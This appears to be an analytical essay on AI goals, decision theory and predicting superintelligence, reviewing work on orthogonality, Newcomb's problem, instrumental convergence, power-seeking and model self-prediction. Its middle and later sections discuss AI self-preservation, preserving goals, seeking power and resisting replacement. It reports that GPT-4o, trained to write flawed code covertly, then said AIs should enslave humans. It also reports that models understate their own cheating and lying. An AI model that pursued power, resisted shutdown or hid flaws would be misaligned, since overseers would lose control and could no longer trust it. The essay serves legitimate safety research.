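Hortense's trouble is that her plans conflict over time, which is a failure of coherence. Street also imagined someone who feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't mind it when it comes. His plans don't conflict, and his indifference doesn't seem irrational. The example is therefore weak evidence that an end can be irrational even if it causes no conflict with the agent's other ends.

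### Petersen's case for an ethical superintelligence

Petersen tries to argue from coherence to ethics without claiming that every coherent agent is good. He starts with a standard example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This goal is vaguer than it sounds. It leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that could never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into clips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is far less dangerous. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine will have to learn what its goal is.

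This leads to what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, it must be judging the goal by some further standard, and that standard was its real goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Yet people do seem to learn what they want. When Scrooge comes to value good company over money, we think he has changed his values and is better for it. Petersen suggests that people judge their goals by how coherent they are, meaning how well those goals fit with each other and with their beliefs, and that this standard is substantial enough to guide a choice of goals but too formal to be a goal itself.

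Petersen then considers which goals a machine would have to make coherent. Software can copy, split and merge itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a descendant that carries on its project. The machine expects its successors to serve its purposes, and it will see that its builders expected the same of it. It can work out why they wanted paperclips, and so make useful ones. Even a designer who built it for revenge would have inherited purposes from other people. Since no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's, the machine ends up looking for the most coherent way to combine everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

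The first half of this argument is better than the second. Most goals that people would give a machine are vague, and a machine might well use what it knows about its designers to make those goals precise. But the lack of a sharp line between two things is no reason to treat them alike. People work during the day and sleep at night, even though there is no exact moment when one becomes the other. In the same way, a machine could give great weight to its designers' goals and almost none to those of strangers. Understanding why something made you also doesn't commit you to its purpose. People use contraception even though they know that evolution shaped their desires in ways that led to more children.

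Petersen gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. He also excludes machines with simple goals. If engineers could specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size, and the goal of making such paperclips were enough to drive a superintelligence, he thinks "we would still be in serious trouble".

### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, approach the question from the other side. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity from two premises:

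1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They think each premise is true on some reading, but that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities taken further, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

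The obvious repair is to use the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. Suppose both are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision, so a mind that exceeds people in every domain should be able to do so too. Müller and Cannon see four ways to deny this: such a mind can't reflect on its goals, or can but doesn't, or reflects but never revises them, or revises them but doesn't act on the result. They object that humans sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result.

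Now suppose that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. A chess program that considers only the board is no threat to anyone. To become dangerous, it has to look beyond the board and notice that getting more electricity, or killing its opponent, would improve its results. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can take this wider view would not also consider whether winning matters. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. On the usual account, it can think "I can win if I pay the human a bribe" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", a distinction they call arbitrary.

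### Judging a goal by the same goal

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but argues that it would judge them by the goals it already has. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It will judge the two goals by which leads to more paperclips, so it will usually keep the one it has, however well it reflects.

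He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, for example. The Go program can consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. But if utility means games won, and the killing wouldn't change how many it wins, the claim is false. The critics could instead define utility by counting violations of the Ten Commandments. The program would then conclude that killing everyone has negative utility, but it would act no differently, because it doesn't use that measure to choose its actions.

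Both premises of the argument can use a single meaning of "intelligence" that includes reflection on goals, because being able to reflect doesn't imply that a mind will end up with better goals. This answers Müller and Cannon's charge that the argument relies on two meanings. To show that reflection would lead to better goals, they need a further premise, which Häggström says would have to include three claims: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that discovers them will act on them. He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and philosophers dispute every part of it. Even if it were true, people might not be safe, because nobody knows what the moral truths would require. Müller and Cannon see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best.

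However, the reply assumes that the machine has a fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it switched, its goal had never really been paperclips. He now admits that this is partly circular, since critics doubt that a highly intelligent mind would have such stable goals.

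People revise their goals partly because they have many, most of them vague, so they can judge one by the others. A machine with one precise goal would have no other goal to judge it by. A machine that got a mixture of vague goals from its training would be more like a person, and might revise them a great deal as it thought about them. Häggström's argument doesn't show that such a machine would keep its original goals, and Müller and Cannon's doesn't show that the new ones would be good, since people sometimes reason their way into fanaticism. Häggström also mentions a middle possibility, suggested by Armstrong, that reflection leads towards one of several stable sets of goals, depending on where a machine starts. Designers would then have to find a starting point that leads to a good set.

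Häggström describes a case in which even the paperclip maximiser would change its goal. A more powerful machine, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, can read the maximiser's source code and makes it an offer. If the maximiser adopts that goal, the stronger machine will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the stronger machine will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. The maximiser gives in because that leads to more paperclips. But Häggström notes that this depends on the maximiser's decision rule. A machine that never gives in to such threats might not receive any, and one school of decision theory recommends being that kind of machine.

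### Newcomb's problem

The best-known dispute about such rules concerns two boxes. In the version described in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), one box is transparent and contains 1,000 dollars. The other is opaque and contains either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make.

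Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what the predictor did:

$$\text{one box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

It therefore recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice can bring about, and your choice can't change whether the million is already there. If the chance that it is there is $q$, one box is worth $q \times 1{,}000{,}000$ dollars and both boxes are worth 1,000 dollars more, whatever $q$ is, so causal decision theory recommends taking both.

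In both evidential and causal decision theory, a rational agent maximises expected utility, which depends on how probable each outcome is if the agent chooses a given option. Evidential theorists take this "if" to mean "given the news that the agent chooses it", while causal theorists take it to mean "as a result of the agent's choosing it". The axioms of coherence don't determine which reading is right.

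Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, under which an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. In Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor has in effect worked out the same function, so the agent takes one box.

This agrees with evidential theory about Newcomb's problem, but the two can differ elsewhere. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a genetic fault tends to cause both smoking and cancer. On a simple reading, evidential theory tells people not to smoke, because smoking would be bad news about their genes. Causal and functional theory let them smoke if they enjoy it. (Some evidential theorists say that their theory, properly applied, does too.)

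In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million dollars in one box only if it expects you to take just that box when you see the money there. Under both causal and evidential theory, once you see the million, you should take both boxes. Under functional theory, you should leave the other box and its 1,000 dollars behind. That would look like a blunder to most people, but agents who would do it usually find the million, and other agents usually don't.

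### Which theory does better

One-boxers like to point out that they end up richer. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes this precise by asking how much an agent's theory affects the prediction. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which following causal instead of evidential theory raises the chance that the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes. Evidential theory then does better on average if

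$$\Delta > \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.001$$

So the evidential agent does better even when the predictor is poor, as long as the agent's theory shifts the prediction by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If the theory makes no difference to the prediction, the causal agent does better.

Causal theorists can accept this without conceding that they are wrong. On their view, the predictor rewards people for being irrational, and someone already facing the boxes would still be 1,000 dollars better off taking both. They can also agree that people do better by becoming one-boxers before the predictor examines them. A machine that could rewrite itself, and expected a predictor to examine it tomorrow, would have a causal reason to make the change today. Such machines might therefore behave alike in many cases, whichever theory they started with. But the causal reason applies only to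 predictions the change can still influence, so a machine that started with causal theory and was examined yesterday would keep taking both boxes.

Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the debate between the two theories as ongoing, with several contemporary philosophers leaning towards the evidential side. In a 2020 survey, about 39 per cent of professional philosophers chose both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the most common answer. A superintelligence with flawless reasoning and ordinary goals would therefore look irrational to some experts whichever choice it made. Anyone trying to predict that choice would need to know its decision theory as well as its goals and beliefs.

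### What language models choose

A machine faces something similar to Newcomb's problem whenever it deals with a copy of itself. If two copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each can expect the other to reason as it does. An evidential agent cooperates because its cooperation is strong evidence that its copy will too. A causal agent betrays its copy because its choice can't affect what the copy does.

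Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine language models on this game. They told each model how similar its decision-making was to the other player's, from 0 to 100 per cent, and recorded ten decisions at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o betrayed the other player essentially every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six models went from never cooperating at 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100, and most of the change came before similarity reached 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed the other player at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a similarity of 80 per cent, then dropped back to zero at higher scores.

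The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly for their own benefit. They often treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, but the score doesn't specify what that player does the rest of the time. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual betrayal gives each 1, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the other player betrays the rest of the time, cooperating is better when the score is above about 33 per cent. If it instead does the opposite of what the model does, the score has to be above about 71 per cent. Two models could therefore follow the same decision theory and still choose differently because they make different assumptions about the other player.

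Other results are harder for any theory to explain. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random noise. Some models also cooperated less when Kundu and colleagues described the same measure in terms of differences instead of similarities.

The forum post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test of seven leading models from early 2026. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to another puzzle.) All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem. The tester then cut the million to 1,001 dollars. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, this makes one box worth about 991 dollars on average and both boxes about 1,010, so evidential theory recommends taking both. Only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both. Grok 4 calculated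 the same figures as DeepSeek but still took one box. The models that answered the smoking question chose to smoke, which together with one-boxing fits functional theory best. However, the models may have picked up the answers popular among people who discuss these puzzles online, and the tester asked each question only a few times.

A larger test, DTBench, measures whether a model understands the theories separately from which one it favours. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and 130 about the model's own attitudes, which have no objectively correct answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of the questions with correct answers right, compared with 40 per cent expected from guessing.

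On the attitude questions, more capable models tend to side more with evidential theory. Kundu and colleagues cite this result from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 and say that earlier work by Oesterheld and others found the same trend. Better reasoners could be seeing the merits of evidential theory, but the trend could equally come from what developers train their best models on. Some of the questions also measure more than a model's view of decision theory. In one that *Opus 4.7 Part 1* quotes, a programmer asks an assistant whether her learning program will behave as she wants, and the assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that acts more like a causal theorist. Asked whether the assistant must warn her, Opus 4.7 said no all four times. The benchmark counts this as the causal answer, though a model could give it because of its views on what an assistant owes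 a user.

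## Predicting the behaviour of a more intelligent system

An observer who can't follow a machine's reasoning may still be able to predict what it will achieve. For example, people who bet on a chess champion know who will probably win, although they couldn't choose the champion's moves themselves.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett explained the intentional stance by comparing three ways to predict a chess computer. An observer who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics to work out what every part of the machine will do. One who takes the design stance studies the program and assumes that the machine runs it correctly. One who takes the intentional stance asks what the machine wants, what it knows about the board, and what it would be sensible to do next. This observer can predict that the machine won't give away its queen for nothing, without knowing anything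 about circuits or code.

Nobody can track every particle in a computer, so the physical stance is useless in practice. The design stance works well for a pocket calculator but badly for a neural network, because nobody wrote the billions of numbers that determine what the network does. The intentional stance is often the only one left.

Dennett argued that the beliefs we attribute when we take the intentional stance are more than a useful fiction for observers who can't do better. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* describes his thought experiment about physicists who could predict closing prices on Wall Street from the movements of particles, without ever thinking of a broker as having beliefs. Dennett argued that they would miss a real pattern. A broker can order the same shares by phone, by letter or with a nod, and the effect on the price is the same even though the particles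 move quite differently each time. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes his conclusion that belief is objective, but that people can detect it only by using the intentional stance. On this view, a superintelligence could have beliefs and goals even if engineers learned to predict it from its circuits alone.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Chess ratings show how much an observer can predict without knowing any moves. Under the Elo system, a player who leads an opponent by $d$ rating points has an expected score of

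$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, so the stronger player should score about 91 points in 100 games. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 800 about 0.99.

As the gap in ability between two players grows, the weaker one can be more confident about the result but less able to predict the moves. This is called Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who doubted that authors could write realistic characters much more intelligent than themselves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To build a better player than themselves, its programmers had to give up the ability to predict all its moves, because anyone who could do so could play just as well by making those moves. But they still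 knew that it would try to win. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence*, a passenger whose friend is driving her to the airport may not be able to predict a single turn but can predict that they will arrive.

This kind of prediction requires knowing the system's goal. If Deep Blue's programmers had made losing its goal, a spectator who expected it to win would have been wrong, because it would have used its skill at chess to lose. Someone who is only 60 per cent sure that a machine has a certain goal can't be much more than 60 per cent sure that it will achieve that goal, unless the outcome was likely anyway.

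Predicting a more intelligent system's behaviour also requires trusting its competence at the task. Elo ratings justify that trust with a record of past games, but no such record exists for a superintelligence acting in the world. Even a long record can mislead if the next opponent is unlike the earlier ones. The Go program KataGo, for example, lost to people who knew its blind spot.

A chessboard also limits what a program can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. A superintelligence connected to the internet would have no such boundary. People could block every route to a result that they could think of and still not know whether others remained.

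More capable systems are sometimes easier to predict, even in detail. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* notes that two powerful chess programs are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem the same way, if people can solve it too. A strong program will find a forced checkmate, while a weak one might play any move. People can therefore predict a superintelligence's actions most accurately when they already know the best action.

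### Predicting means without knowing ends

Omohundro and Bostrom tried to predict how an intelligent machine would behave without knowing its goal. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of π and one whose goal is to paint a logo on the moon could both use more energy and better computers. Each is also more likely to achieve its goal if that goal doesn't change. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. His list of useful intermediate goals includes staying in existence, preserving one's final goals, improving one's own thinking, and getting better technology and more resources. He inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

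The philosopher Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if something would help an agent achieve its ends, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. Thorstad makes the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

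A defender could reply that acquiring resources would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so the defender is assuming something about the machine's desires, which the argument was supposed to avoid. Gallow is right about downsides such as lost time. But the chance of failure falls as ability rises, whatever the machine wants.

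### Gallow's random desires

To find out what follows from instrumental rationality alone, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia that always maximises expected utility. Nobody knows what Sia wants, so he treats its desires as random. He assigns each complete way the world could turn out a randomly drawn number for how much Sia wants it. The draws have the same average for every world and are equally likely to fall above or below it. They are also independent, so learning one number gives no information about the others.

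If Sia has just two options and no later choices, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to build a bigger computer and the other is to switch itself off. Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or later choices.

Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act that could lead to many worlds is an average of many random numbers, and such averages tend to be middling, so the act is seldom the best option or the worst. If the numbers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is

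$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if Sia chooses act $A$. This is $\sigma$ for an act with a certain result and $\sigma/2$ for one with four equally likely results. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. With three acts, none can have a chance below 25 per cent.

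Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or change them in a way that will make it choose $a$. Keeping them gives Sia the higher of two random values, while changing them gives it only one. If all three values come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

Finally, Sia tends to choose options that allow more choices later. Suppose it sees a new prize each day for ten days and can take only one. The first prize has a 1 in 10 chance of being its favourite, so nine times in ten it will wait. But this isn't a bias towards staying alive. If the safe option ends the game and surviving Russian roulette leads to more choices, Sia will probably play roulette.

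Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the prediction that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe. An act can also be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People who have to pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

The mathematics is sound, but it relies on the strong assumption that the numbers are independent. Under that assumption, Sia might love a world with 1,000 paperclips and hate one that differs only by having 1,001. Most goals that people would train a machine to pursue treat similar outcomes alike. Money and energy are useful partly because they help bring about many similar outcomes. Gallow shows that rationality alone predicts little about a machine with completely unknown desires. His result is much weaker evidence about a machine whose desires came from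 training on human tasks, and he says that questions about future systems' desires need empirical work.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects to the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to pursue the goals it has. This may show that the agent isn't irrational, but it makes less difference to prediction, because a machine that chooses according to its present goal, as Sia does, will often keep that goal anyway.

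### Tarsney's definition of power

The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a more favourable result. He also imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals are unknown, but he makes different assumptions about those goals:

- There are at least three possible outcomes, and a finite number of them.
- Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely set of goals.
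- No set of goals is ruled out in advance, except that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about, and asks which of two positions the agent will choose, without assuming that the utilities are independent. The table gives his results for four ways one position can be more powerful than another.

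| What the more powerful position offers | How likely the agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | More likely than not |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift each one in any direction | Certain |
| More lotteries, but only after swapping some outcomes | At least as likely as not |
| Room in every direction, but only after swapping some outcomes | More likely than not |

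Money might give an agent the kind of power in the second row, if it raises the chance of success whatever the agent is trying to do. Survival usually gives at least the kind in the first row. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so only one lottery is available to it. If it survives, it can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has other options. Free information works the same way, because an agent can always ignore it.

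Most real choices involve giving up one ability to gain another, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one such an agent will prefer. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the rest at 1/6.

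An agent that gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0 gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the bad outcome, but only 5/6 by making a good one more likely. An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other three a utility of 0 gets 1/3 by ruling out a bad outcome and 1/2 by making the good one more likely. An observer who doesn't know an agent's utilities can't predict which position it will choose.

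The prediction that a machine would seek power is much stronger if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. A machine with almost any goal would have reason to seek such power, unless doing so required large sacrifices or it expected to do well without it. Instrumental convergence may predict little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much power.

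A machine can also gain power without people losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so agreeable that each would accept any topping the others suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, more power for one usually means less for another.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly because they count outcomes differently. Tarsney allows an agent to reach the same outcome by different routes, so a machine that stays alive and does nothing can get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. In Gallow's main model, different acts never lead to the same world, and Sia might hate being alive and idle. The same issue arose with Ngo's traveller, who had either wasted 150 dollars or enjoyed a round trip. Tarsney's model suits a machine that developers trained to get results and that doesn't care how it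 gets them, but Gallow's shows that a machine can be rational and still care.

### Inferring beliefs from a model's answers

Researchers have begun to test the intentional stance on language models. In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single inferred belief could predict many of a model's answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

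- patients who might have chronic kidney disease;
- games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf;
- social science experiments, where the model had to predict which of two groups would have the higher average result.

Each case had one unknown with two possible answers, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. The researchers asked 16 questions about it. Three were about how likely the answer was to be yes, and 13 required a decision, such as whether to vote to eliminate the player.

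They then assumed that one hidden number $z$, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For each decision, they fitted a simple formula:

$$\text{log-odds of acting} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{log-odds of } z$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how high the belief must be before the model tends to act, and $\beta$ sets how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. $\beta$ must be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. For new cases, they estimated $z$ from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others.

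For the most capable models, the formula's predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also stayed accurate in domains and for types of instruction that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

The researchers also described the same decision in different ways. They might tell a model to act if the probability was above one third, tell it that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet that would win 2 points or lose 1. All three call for the same choice from an agent that maximises expected points. When the choice was a bet, weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest model. For the best models, asking only for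 a probability gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

These results are compatible with the inconsistencies Potash found, because a single number can predict which patients a model will send for testing even if the model's probabilities for related claims don't add up exactly.

This is good evidence that the intentional stance works for simple decisions, but long projects are harder to predict. Each decision stood alone and depended on one unknown, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Many of the prompts also specified what the model should aim for. When an observer knows neither an agent's beliefs nor its goals, many combinations of the two will fit the same behaviour. Someone who leaves her umbrella at home may expect dry weather, or she may like getting wet. A machine that works for weeks would also form thousands of beliefs, and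 its early choices would affect its later ones.

It is also unclear whether the belief belongs to the model or to a particular copy of it. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two copies of one model can therefore reach different beliefs about the same patient, and an observer who has studied one copy will predict the other less well.

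### Asking a model what it would do

An observer might save effort by asking the machine to predict its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this with nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. It used nine tests of behaviour such as discrimination, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. In one test, a user challenged a model's correct answers to exam questions, and the researchers recorded how often the model gave in on each subject. They then compared these rates with the model's predictions.

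The table shows the average correlation between each kind of prediction and the model's real behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the prediction was no help.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
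| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing them | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing them | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was therefore no better than asking it about AI in general, and it was much worse than watching what other models did. When a high rate was harmful, the models also predicted a rate about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent.

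More capable models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its accuracy on the kind of prediction it practised, but also changed its behaviour, so its predictions partly described how it had behaved before training.

These results concern habits across many situations, and a model may still have a lot of information about a particular answer it is about to give. But the results are a good reason not to be reassured by a model's statement that it would never cheat. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a general picture of how AI assistants behave from text about AI assistants, and that their descriptions of themselves rely on this picture.

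### Models as characters

Some researchers think such a picture affects what models do, not just what they say about themselves. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. A network that has learned to continue human writing can continue the words of a nurse, a con man or a helpful assistant. Researchers at Anthropic gave a related account in 2026, in which early training teaches a network to portray many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. To predict what the model will do, an observer asks what that sort of character would do.

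Shanahan gives the example of a chatbot playing twenty questions. A person who claims to have thought of an object normally has one in mind, but a chatbot may not have settled on anything. If the players ask it several times, from the same point in the game, to reveal the object, it may name a different one each time, and each may fit the answers it has already given. An observer who assumed that the chatbot had a particular object in mind would be wrong, but one who expected it to play like a person would have predicted the game quite well.

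The character model also explains a result that is odd for a rational agent. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as that AIs should enslave humans. Those answers would not help an agent whose only goal was to write flawed code. But if training selects a character, secretly writing flawed code suggests a malicious one. When the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code to use in a security class, which would suggest a helpful teacher, the trained model hardly ever gave malicious answers.

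The two models also lead to different predictions about a machine that learns it will be replaced tomorrow. A rational agent with a long-term goal should resist if resistance is likely to work and keep quiet if it isn't. A character should do whatever fits the part. If the situation resembles a story about a rebellious AI, the machine might resist even with no chance of success. It might cooperate in a situation that resembles an ordinary office, even when escape would be easy. Researchers could test this by varying the chance of success separately from the kind of situation the machine appears to be in.

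The models can agree, however, because a character may have goals and pursue them well. The character model also applies only to systems that learned from human writing, and it may become less accurate as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. A system could keep the assistant's polite voice while its choices came to depend mainly on what had scored well in training.

### How each model can fail

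The table compares the three approaches and how each is likely to fail.

| Model | What it predicts well | If the system is inconsistent | If its concepts are foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agent with a known goal | The results of tasks it is good at | Predictions may hold on average but fail in a particular case | Observers may describe the goal wrongly and expect the wrong result |
| Rational agent with an unknown goal | Choices where one option gives far more power | It may have no lasting goal that power would serve | Observers may not recognise what gives it power |
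| Human-like character | Everyday behaviour in situations like those people write about | Observers must know which character each situation brings out | There may be no human character to compare it with |

Inconsistency matters less when an observer is interested in the overall result of many attempts. If a system's errors vary from one attempt to the next, as Hägele and colleagues found on long tasks, a company running a thousand copies may still be able to predict how many will succeed. That prediction is of little use to someone who has to rely on one copy to do something irreversible.

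Concepts that differ from ours are harder to detect. Spectators knew what counted as a win for Deep Blue, whatever concepts it used, because the rules of chess define winning. Few goals outside games are so clear. Suppose a machine learns to improve patients' health, and its concept of health matches the human one in every case its developers test. They will predict its results correctly until it finds a treatment that improves health under its concept but not under theirs. Its earlier successes will have made them more confident in the wrong prediction.
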